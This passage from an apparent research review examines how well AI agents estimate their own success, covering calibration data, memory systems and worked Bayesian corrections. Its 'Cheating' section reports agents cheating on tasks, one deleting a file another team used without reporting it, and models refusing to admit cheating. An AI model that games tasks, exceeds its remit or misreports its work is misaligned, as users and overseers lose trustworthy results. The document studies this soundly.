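Not every model shows the gaps of 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found after the work. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how confident four models said they were after finishing a task. The table covers SWE-bench Verified, where each model wrote its patch in a single call, and AppWorld, where an agent does everyday jobs in simulated apps.

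| Model | Success, SWE-bench Verified | ECE | AUROC | Success, AppWorld | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 0.18 | 0.83 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 0.14 | 0.76 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 0.11 | 0.79 | 72% | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Average overconfidence can't be larger than the ECE, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overconfident by at most 11 points on average on SWE-bench Verified. It may have been underconfident, since the ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Its stated confidence was better calibrated on exam-style questions, with an ECE of 0.03 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.04 on competition mathematics.

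Gemini's calibration may have improved between versions more because the newer model succeeded more often than because it judged its chances better. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the older model predicted a success rate of about 81% on SWE-bench Verified and the newer one about 76%. The forecasts hardly changed, while the actual success rate rose by 27 points, bringing it closer to them. But the newer model's AUROC also rose, from 0.70 to 0.83, which a higher success rate alone wouldn't explain. Qwen's results show that calibration on one test can be a poor guide to calibration on another. Its ECE was 0.14 on the software repairs and 0.40 in the simulated apps.

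### Underconfidence

Models sometimes underestimate themselves too. The clearest case above is Claude Opus 4.5 at the 75% mark, where it forecast a 17% chance of success on average and succeeded 27% of the time.

An agent whose forecasts vary less than its actual success rates can be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. For example, an agent that always predicts about a 75% chance of success will be about 45 points too high on tasks it solves 30% of the time and about 20 points too low on tasks it solves 95% of the time. Lowering all of its forecasts by the same amount would make it even more underconfident on the easy tasks.

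Schwarz (2026) describes four cases in which a forecasting agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed a question correctly but then gave a probability that was too cautious for its own analysis. The questions were about world events, so these cases show a weakness in turning reasoning into probabilities, not a low opinion of its own abilities. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* found that confidence also varies between models, with some acting as if they were overconfident in their knowledge and others as if they were underconfident.

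Training text could be another cause, because most of what it contains about AI describes earlier, weaker systems. A model that judged its chances by those descriptions would predict failure on tasks it can now complete. This could matter for abilities that appeared recently, but it can't be the main influence in the experiments above. Barkan, Kaddour, Suvarna and their colleagues all asked for forecasts before any work began, when a model has little to go on except its general expectations, and every model they tested was too optimistic.

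### Why overconfidence doesn't prove that selection caused it

Training and selection can produce overconfidence, as the previous section explained, but a deployed model's overconfidence doesn't show that they caused it. Barkan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which models were given their own past results, but the overconfident forecasts reported above come from models that hadn't been given any, so an inflated track record can't explain their overconfidence. If selection contributed, it must have done so earlier, by shaping the habits that produce the forecasts.

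To test for that, researchers would need forecasts from the same model before and after a stage of training. Suvarna and colleagues come closest, because they tested both Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is the same model with additional training. On the easier terminal tasks, that training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average forecast by about 3, so overconfidence fell from 38 points to 22. Further training for success can therefore reduce overconfidence, though this is only one pair of models, and Qwen3.5-9B had already been through post-training.

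Agents are also more likely to look overconfident on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 22% of the time, its average forecast can be 78 points too high but only 22 points too low. An agent that forecast random percentages would average 50% and look overconfident by 28 points.

The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives 1,000 tasks an 80% chance each and solves 800, so it is perfectly calibrated. To make a harder test, a benchmark designer keeps all 200 failed tasks but only 100 of the solved ones. If the model gets the same results again, it will solve 33% of the new test while still forecasting 80%. It will look overconfident by 47 points, although neither the model nor its forecasts have changed. Some of the measured overconfidence may therefore come from the selection of tasks rather than the selection of the model.

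## How models use their own past results

The overconfident forecasts in the previous section came from models that had no past results to consult. Human forecasters improve by writing down their predictions and checking them against what happened. A language model could do the same if its context included its past predictions and their outcomes.

### Nine paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. Before each one, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The earlier contracts stayed in the model's context, along with its decisions, programs and results. The researchers also told the model in its instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

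The tasks came from two groups, 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half of the contracts were within its ability. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract.

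By the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecast had barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's forecast had fallen somewhat, and it accepted only about half of the offers from around the fifth contract on. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

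A model can learn from an even record of successes and failures and still forecast a success rate above 50%. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as results from ten earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be (8 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 67%, because the eight new results carry less weight than the starting estimate. But if its forecast fell only to 78%, the model would be giving its starting estimate the weight of more than 100 earlier tasks.

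Most of the rise in profits came from accepting fewer contracts, because the models became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random wouldn't have helped. The average profit per offer is

share accepted × (2 × success rate on accepted contracts − 1)

which is zero at any level of acceptance if half of the accepted contracts fail. The models could already rank the tasks better than chance, but this ability is worth little to a model that accepts nearly everything. A model that accepts only the half it rates highest, and solves 70% of those, earns 20 cents per offer.

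A model that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. The models behaved as if they were risk-averse, accepting only when their estimates were well above 50%. Sonnet 3.5's caution roughly offset its overconfidence, so it accepted about the right number of contracts. Its probabilities were still too high, though, and would mislead a user who relied on them.

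The models received results only for contracts they accepted, so their decisions also determined what their records contained. An overconfident model accepts too many contracts, and the resulting failures tend to correct its overconfidence if it takes them into account. Underconfidence can last indefinitely, because the model gets no results for tasks it declined but could have done.

### Whether a model reads its own record best

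A model might have an advantage in interpreting its own results, because it may know something about itself that the record doesn't contain. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for this advantage by training models to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question would be right. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict its own correctness and the other's.

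Llama and Qwen each predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly. Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well. The two scores therefore can't show that either model knew which questions Llama would get wrong, and their similarity isn't good evidence that Llama has no special knowledge of itself.

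In the same experiments, when the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen predicted their correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is stronger on MMLU and more likely to know the right answer, which evidently helped it more than having written the answers helped Llama.

Xiao and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight different models, including its own. They compared it with copies trained on a single model's graded answers.

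| Model whose answers are judged | AUROC after training on that model's record | AUROC after training on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |

Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better when it was trained on other models' results as well as its own. It also judged Phi-3-mini's answers better than a copy trained only on Phi-3-mini's results, even though it had seen none of those results itself. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the version trained on eight models' results saw about eight times as many graded answers. Xiao and colleagues found that the ability to judge an answer using the predictor's own knowledge carried over best from one model to another. Models also tend to find the same questions hard, which helped.

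The predictor worked less well on a new kind of question. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting the probabilities using 5% of the TriviaQA results (roughly 700 graded answers) cut the error to 0.031. The other models' histories were enough to rank the answers, but setting the overall level of the probabilities required results from the new kind of task.

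A record can also help without training, if the model reading it is capable enough. Xiao and colleagues put five similar questions and Gemma3-27B's graded answers in the prompt. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC for predicting Gemma's correctness from 0.73 to 0.80. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't improve.

### Strangers to themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked more broadly what models know about their own behavior. They mostly asked models to predict their own misconduct, such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputes an answer, cheating to score points, misusing tools, and lying under pressure. Only one of their nine evaluations concerned success, and it measured how often a model answered correctly in each MMLU subject.

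They measured how a model's behavior varied between situations, then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track them at all. The table gives the average over all evaluations and the result for accuracy by subject.

| Prediction method | All evaluations | Accuracy by subject |
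|---|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, given its own measured results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.83 |

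Seeing its own history helped a model, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, did better with the same history. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been a better reader than the others, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models read their own histories and one another's. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own history and 0.25 when it read another's, so the models had no advantage with their own records. Three frontier models, tested with and without reasoning, showed no clear sign of better self-knowledge than the smaller models.

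The low correlations for accuracy partly reflect how little models differ in which subjects are hard for them. Only about 4% of the measurable variation between subjects was particular to one model, which is why the average of other models' results predicted a model's strong and weak subjects so well. A developer can therefore learn a lot about which tasks will be hard for a new model from older models' results on the same tasks.

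But a correlation doesn't measure overall level. Two models can do worst on the same subjects while one averages 60% and the other 90%. A model can't learn from other models' results which of these it is, and the forecasts that Suvarna and colleagues' models made suggest that models judge their own level poorly. A model's own record is therefore most useful for estimating its overall level. An error from selection also does the most harm here, because the winner's curse raises the recorded average.

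Asking a model about itself also made its predictions more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and they predicted higher accuracy scores for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, which was at least as accurate and removed much of the flattery. Any optimism that models have about AI in general would remain.

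They also trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict what was in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. A developer who trains a model on its own success rates could have the same problem and would need to measure the rates again afterwards.

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied results that nobody had selected for success. A model that interprets such results well might still fail to discount a record that selection had inflated.

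### Evidence for inner access

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Blandfort and Pawar object that the second model had only a limited number of examples to learn from and may have done worse for that reason.

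Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, studied whether models can report on their own *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Lindsey found that models have some ability to do this, and that more capable models do it better.

These findings can be consistent with the negative ones. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its response to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training can teach it to report some feature of the response. A success rate over hundreds of tasks, however, isn't represented in any single computation. On this view, a model might detect that it is struggling with the current task but be unable to estimate how often it succeeds at such tasks without learning the rate from a record.

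Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested models on many questions about their own behavior, including how likely they are to answer correctly and whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" will be right 95% of the time. To correct for this problem, which also affects the comparison between Llama and Qwen, they gave models credit only for beating a simple rule based on overall frequencies.

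Current models improved on this rule, but they made some surprising mistakes. In one test, adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic word problem changed GPT-5.5's usual answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When asked, both models said the statement would not change their answers. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use one of Python's standard functions, because programmers usually solve it by calling one of them, `max()`. Only one of its five solutions used one.

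Reinforcement learning on such questions improved the overall scores of three smaller open models. Zeng and colleagues then checked whether each trained model was best at predicting itself. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behavior better than Llama did, but when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, the models had an advantage in predicting themselves. The training improved the predictions, but the experiments don't show that it did so by giving the models access to their inner workings.

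### A signal for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a model's internal estimate of whether its current approach will work, using Qwen3-8B for most experiments. They first had Claude write transcripts of 300 guessing games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, receives +1 or −1 for each attempt, and eventually works out the rule.

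The researchers fed these transcripts to Qwen and recorded its activations during the first paragraph after the player's discovery. They averaged the activations after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule, then subtracted the average of those before it. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. The further Qwen's activations point in that direction, the more the text seems to be going well. In games with new rules, the same direction separated the text before and after that point with an AUROC above 0.95.

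The signal also appeared in other tasks. After Qwen had attempted 455 competition mathematics problems, the researchers asked it whether each answer was correct. Just before Qwen replied, the signal was usually higher if it went on to express confidence in the answer. The signal fell when Qwen abandoned one line of reasoning for another. Artificially raising the signal made Qwen more likely to say that its answer would be correct and less likely to change direction, while lowering it had the opposite effects. Qwen's stated confidence therefore depends partly on this internal signal, and isn't just a phrase copied from its training text.

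That doesn't make the signal accurate. The mathematics test compared it with Qwen's opinion of its answers, not with whether the answers were right. In a test on 225 programming problems, the signal was usually higher for correct code than for altered code. But one alteration, replacing the variable names with single letters, produced a bigger difference than inserting real bugs did, even though it doesn't stop a program from working. The signal may partly reflect whether code looks normal.

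Training can also raise the signal for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", over other options. The preferred word had the highest signal among the options 21% of the time before training and 36% afterwards. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, those models wrote fewer comments and less code, as Qwen had when its signal was raised artificially. A habit that training had rewarded seems to have made the models more confident in unrelated programming work.

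If using habits that training rewarded raises a deployed model's sense of being on the right track, then its confidence isn't independent of the training that produced its score. The same circularity undermines a log that the model grades itself. A developer could still use such signals by comparing them with real outcomes. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Afzal and colleagues, which found that before a model finishes reasoning, its activations already contain information about whether it will reach the right answer. With enough graded examples, a developer could turn that information into a calibrated probability.

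### Agent memory as a selected record

Many systems that save an agent's notes on earlier tasks keep only the successes. This may be reasonable for their purpose, which is to give the agent methods that work. But the agent can't estimate its success rate from such a memory, because every saved attempt is a success whether the true rate is 20% or 95%.

An agent that saves only its successes can still estimate its success rate if the software also counts its attempts. For example, if the agent has saved 12 successful repairs of a certain kind and the software has counted 15 attempts, the agent can estimate its success rate at 80% without storing the failures. When the agent has no saved successes for a kind of task, the count also shows whether it has never tried one or has tried ten and failed them all.

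Saving the failures themselves might also help an agent do its work. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a memory system that extracts short lessons from both successes and failures, and compares it with two earlier designs. Synapse saves successful attempts in full, and AWM saves routines drawn from successful attempts. The table shows success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks in a simulated online shop. With no memory, the model succeeded on 39.0% of the tasks.

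| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Failures seem to help only if the system is designed to use them. AWM looks for routines to repeat, and a failed attempt may contain routines to avoid. The evidence is thin, because the shop has only 187 tasks and adding failures to ReasoningBank raised the number completed by just six. There is stronger evidence that ReasoningBank helps overall. Across all of WebArena, the benchmark that includes the shop, it raised the success rates of three models by 5 to 8 points. On a second web benchmark, Mind2Web, where agents rarely completed a whole task, the gains were below 2 points.

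The agent had no access to the true results in these experiments. A language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and was right 72.7% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate stayed about the same. A lesson can be good advice even if the judge mislabeled the attempt it came from.

The same labels would make a poor track record. If the judge is equally likely to misjudge a success and a failure, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 64% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time will appear to succeed 36%. If the judge's only mistakes are approving failures, an agent with a true success rate of 40% will appear to succeed 67% of the time. Before an agent uses its memory to estimate its reliability, someone has to measure how often the judge approves failures and how often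 it rejects successes.

### When memory makes agents worse

The lessons a model draws from its past attempts are interpretations, and they can be wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong lesson might return after it is deleted. The agent follows the lesson on a new task and saves the attempt. Deleting the lesson doesn't remove that attempt, so the system can later extract the same wrong lesson from it.

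Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of memory in three open models on three sets of simulated tasks (household chores, online shopping and science experiments). Each average below is the mean of their nine results for one kind of memory.

| What the memory keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Past attempts and their results | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Past attempts and lessons | 49.3% |
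| Past attempts, with temporary lessons written for each new task | 59.9% |

The title overstates the danger, because on average every kind of memory in the table beat having none. Adding stored lessons to the past attempts lowered the success rate in seven of the nine comparisons, but some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Writing lessons when they are needed and then discarding them worked best overall. This fits the idea that wrong lessons do harm because they are kept, but the system that did this also had a more sophisticated way of choosing what to do with past attempts.

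That method is a simple example of an agent using its own track record. For each new task, the system can show the agent past attempts as they are, or have it draw one of three kinds of lesson from them: actions to copy, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid. To choose, the system looks up the results of similar tasks and computes a weighted average for each option:

estimated reward = Σ (weight × reward) / Σ weight

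The reward is the task's result minus a small penalty for any extra work spent writing lessons. The system gives more weight to results from tasks that resemble the new one, and to recent results, because older ones came from an agent with a different memory. It then adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the system finds three similar tasks where the agent drew up a plan. Their weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent succeeded at the first and third. Ignoring the charge, the estimated reward for planning is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. This estimate may be good enough for choosing between four options, but it would be a poor forecast to give a user because it rests on only three results. If planning is chosen because it has the highest of four noisy estimates, its estimate is also subject to the winner's curse.

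*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separated the tasks that memory helps an agent solve from those it causes the agent to fail. With no memory, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 79.5% across eight sets of tasks. Three existing memory systems raised this average to between 80.3% and 81.7%. ReasoningBank had the highest average of the three but did worse than no memory on four of the eight sets.

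To measure the harm, Lee and colleagues took the tasks that the agent had solved in at least two of three attempts without memory, and counted how often it failed them with memory. The agent had solved some of these tasks partly by luck, so it was bound to fail some of them anyway. When the researchers ran it again without memory, it failed 9.7% of them. With the existing memory systems, it failed at a similar or higher rate. A list of tasks that an agent has solved is also a selected record, so the agent shouldn't expect to solve all of them again.

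The researchers also looked at 355 cases in which the agent failed a task with memory after solving it in all three attempts without it. A language model compared the attempts and traced 52% of the failures to a note that the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the note was wrong. In one household task, according to one note, the job was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, but the attempt that the note came from showed otherwise. The other notes were mostly correct but applied to a different situation, or the agent misused them.

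WikiTrace links each lesson to the attempt that produced it and instructs the agent to check that attempt when the lesson is unclear, when it conflicts with another lesson, or when the attempt failed. With the lessons alone, the agent succeeded at 87.0% of tasks and failed 6.5% of those it had previously solved. When it could also check the original attempts, its success rate was 90.2% and its failure rate on previously solved tasks was 4.5%.

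These experiments measured whether memory helps an agent succeed, not whether it helps the agent predict success, but the same precaution applies to a track record. A note such as "I am reliable at booking flights" is a lesson drawn from results, and an agent can't correct it for luck or selection without the results themselves. If the memory keeps every attempt, its outcome and who judged it, the agent can recalculate its success rate whenever it learns something new about how the record came about.

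## A calibrated self-assessment, worked through, and a test for it

The agent that completed 18 of 20 test tasks needs to know how reliable comparable candidates are to give its user a better estimate of its success rate than 90%. Suppose the candidates' long-run success rates follow a Beta(6, 4) distribution. Beta distributions describe rates between 0 and 1, and their two numbers work like counts of successes and failures, so this one carries as much information as six successes in ten earlier tasks. The average rate is 60%, and nine candidates in ten have rates between about 35% and 83%.

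The agent adds its own successes to the first number and its failures to the second. The average of a beta distribution is the first number divided by the sum of both, so the new estimate is

(6 + 18) / (6 + 4 + 20) = 24 / 30 = 80%

Adding the counts works because the density of Beta(6, 4) at a success rate p is proportional to p⁵ × (1 − p)³. The probability of 18 successes and 2 failures is proportional to p¹⁸ × (1 − p)². Their product, p²³ × (1 − p)⁵, is proportional to the density of Beta(24, 6).

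The 20 real tasks count for twice as much as the ten imaginary ones, so the score raises the estimate by 20 points, two thirds of the way from 60% to 90%. The same score led to an estimate of 81% in an earlier example, but it barely mattered there because the candidates averaged 80% and hardly differed.

If Beta(6, 4) is right and the candidates are independent, the agent does not need to discount further for the number of rivals. About one in 18 such candidates would complete at least 18 tasks, so a company that tried a dozen would have an even chance of finding one.

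Now the agent attempts ten fresh tasks and completes seven. The estimate becomes

(24 + 7) / (30 + 10) = 31 / 40 = 77.5%

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in seven or fewer of ten attempts about a third of the time, so seven out of ten isn't surprisingly low.

Suppose the company then reveals that the agent had also trained on the first 20 tasks. It may have memorized the answers, so the simplest course is to discard those results and keep the rest:

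(6 + 7) / (10 + 10) = 13 / 20 = 65%

That one fact lowers the estimate by 12.5 points, as much as all the earlier steps together. It also makes the estimate less certain, raising its standard deviation from 6.5 points to 10.4. The 18 successes probably still contain some information, but nobody can say how much without knowing how far training on a task raises the score on it. The company could find out by comparing other agents' scores on tasks they trained on with their scores on similar tasks they didn't.

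### Cheating

A log may also include successes that the agent didn't earn. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion.

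Suppose the agent with the estimate of 77.5% cheats in 8% of its runs, and every cheating run is wrongly counted as a success. On average, 2.4 of its 25 successes in 30 tasks would then be false. Counting those as failures lowers the estimate to (31 − 2.4) / 40, or 71.5%. A cheating rate of 0.8% would give 76.9%, and a rate of 18.6% would give about 64%.

Counting the runs where the agent cheated as failures is right for a user who wants to know how often the agent will do the job honestly. If the user can prevent cheating, dropping those runs may be fairer, since the agent might have succeeded without cheating. That gives 28.6 / 37.6, or 76%. The lower figure, which counts those runs as failures, is more accurate if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

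A self-assessment should use the cheating rate for this agent on these tasks, since rates vary widely. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models' attempts at 23 hacking challenges. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was 26.1%. Explicit threats of failure reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Audits also miss cases, so the UK government's AI Security Institute treats the rates its automatic monitor finds as lower bounds. Asking the agent isn't reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one of the institute's tests cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

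### Inconsistency and harder tasks

The estimate of 77.5% is for one attempt at one new task. A user who needs the same kind of job done correctly every day has to know something else, which is whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones at random. If it always fails the same tasks, the chance of getting four attempts at one task right is still 77.5%. If every attempt is a separate gamble, the chance is about 38%. (Raising 0.775 to the fourth power gives 36%, and uncertainty about the true rate adds the rest.)

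Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From c correct answers out of n, the probability that four attempts drawn from them are all correct is

(c / n) × ((c − 1) / (n − 1)) × ((c − 2) / (n − 2)) × ((c − 3) / (n − 3))

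A model that answers five out of six questions correctly has only about a 48% chance of getting four in a row right, assuming its answers are independent.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each of four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6 Luna's single-try accuracy is close to the agent's. It answered the same question correctly all four times in 61% of cases, which is closer to the 75% expected from perfect consistency than to the roughly 31% expected if each attempt were independent. Rewording the question reduced reliability more than repeating it did. Among the 12 best models, failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, so success on one task is weaker evidence than it seems of success on a near copy.

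These gaps may be larger than an ordinary set of easy questions would show, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The agent also can't use Luna's figure, because the agent does longer tasks. Its log covers 30 tasks attempted once each, so the agent can only give the user the range from 38% to 77.5%.

For harder tasks, the agent can use other models' results to adjust its estimate. In the terminal experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2's odds of success were 2.68 to 1 on the easier set and 1.65 to 1 on the harder one, a factor of 0.62. The agent's 77.5% success rate corresponds to odds of 3.44 to 1, and multiplying by 0.62 gives 2.13 to 1, or 68%. Tmax-9B's results give a factor of 0.37 and an estimate of 56%. If the agent also cheats in 8% of its runs, the range falls to between 48% and 61%. The method assumes that difficulty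 changes every model's odds by a similar proportion, and the gap between 56% and 68% shows that this is only roughly true.

### Data the agent rarely has

| Step | Estimate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with other candidates | 80% | Results of similar candidates, including rejected ones |
| Add ten fresh tasks | 77.5% | New tasks and an outside grader |
| Discard tasks used in training | 65% | A list of the training tasks |
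| Remove cheating, if 8% of runs | 71.5% | An audit of the agent's full logs |
| Require four correct tries | 38% to 77.5% | Repeated attempts at the same tasks |
| Move to harder tasks | 56% to 68% | Other models' results on both kinds of task |

A patient user can collect fresh results and repeated attempts, and published benchmarks often cover the last row. The data for the first, third and fourth rows usually has to come from the developer.

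Public leaderboards can partly replace the missing candidates. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples the test tasks and reranks the models to estimate how much luck raises the top scores and lowers the bottom ones. But a leaderboard shows only the models that somebody entered. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) deals with the variants that a developer tried but never published. An outside auditor can't estimate how strongly the hidden variants' results were correlated, so the method produces a curve of possible answers instead of one number.

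An agent could do the same with its prior. If comparable agents' success rates cluster tightly around 60%, as in Beta(60, 40), its 25 successes in 30 tasks imply a rate of 65%. If those rates vary widely, as in Beta(3, 2), the same record implies 80%.

### The cost of shrinking too far

An agent that lacks these data might choose the lowest plausible figure to be safe, but this can be worse than making no correction. If the right estimate is 77.5%, giving the uncorrected 90% adds 0.125², or 0.016, to the expected Brier score. Giving the lowest plausible figure, 60%, adds 0.175², or 0.031, about twice as much.

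How much an error in the estimate matters depends on the user's decision. Suppose a success saves an hour and a failure takes two hours to repair. Delegating is worthwhile if the success rate is above 67%. At 77.5%, it saves an average of about 20 minutes a task. If the agent needlessly discards its first 20 results and reports 65%, the user will do the work by hand and miss out on saving about 32 hours over 100 tasks. Reporting 90% would do no harm here, because the user would still correctly delegate.

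If a failure wastes eight hours, overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. Delegating saves time only if the success rate is above 89%, so an overconfident estimate of 90% will lead the user to delegate and lose about an hour per task on average. The model can serve both users with an accurate number, but not with a single cautious one.

### Existing tests of selection reasoning

Current models can easily do the arithmetic above, but they also need to notice when it applies. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) argues on theoretical grounds that they often won't, because they make good use of the samples they see but neglect how those samples arose.

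*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of this. It tested 20 models for 30 human biases. For survivorship bias, each model rated how useful a characteristic was for telling good items from bad ones. One version of the prompt gave the characteristic's frequency among good items and among bad items. Both frequencies were between 90% and 95%, so the characteristic was nearly useless. The other version gave only the frequency among good items. The bias score was the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. It averaged 0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.79, and random answers scored −0.01.

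The score is hard to interpret. A model that rates the characteristic 1 out of 7 when it sees both frequencies, and 5 when it sees one, scores 0.8. A model that rates it 5 both times scores 0, although it failed to recognize that the characteristic was useless even when it saw both frequencies. This may be why weak models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo looked almost unbiased. There was also no exact right answer when one frequency was missing.

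*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 30 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about designing drones. The agent decides how strongly to protect each part and sends out small batches to learn what works. It sees the damage only on drones that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy find the drone, so many survivors have broken antennas. An agent that ignores the missing drones will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones.

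The best model's final designs survived 68.0% of the time, while the best possible designs survived 78% to 85% of the time, depending on the scenario. When the researchers gave the models a balanced sample instead of only survivors, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. The gain was similar, from 65.4% to 72.6%, when the models had to submit a design in a single turn. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes.

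The game also produced a winner's curse. Among designs that had survived 75% to 85% of the time in small trials, survival fell by an average of 4.5 points in the final test of 1,000 drones. Where the agent had explained the mechanism correctly, survival rose by 3 points. These results show that selection makes the game harder, but a low score could also come from poor experiments or from giving up on a good design, as some agents did.

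Auctions are a cleaner test of whether a model allows for the number of rivals. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of its value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it, and more so when there are more bidders. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), GPT-4o lost an average of 2.54 per auction when it won against three rivals and 5.55 when it won against six. It didn't lower its bids enough to allow for the likelihood that a winning bidder's estimate was too high.

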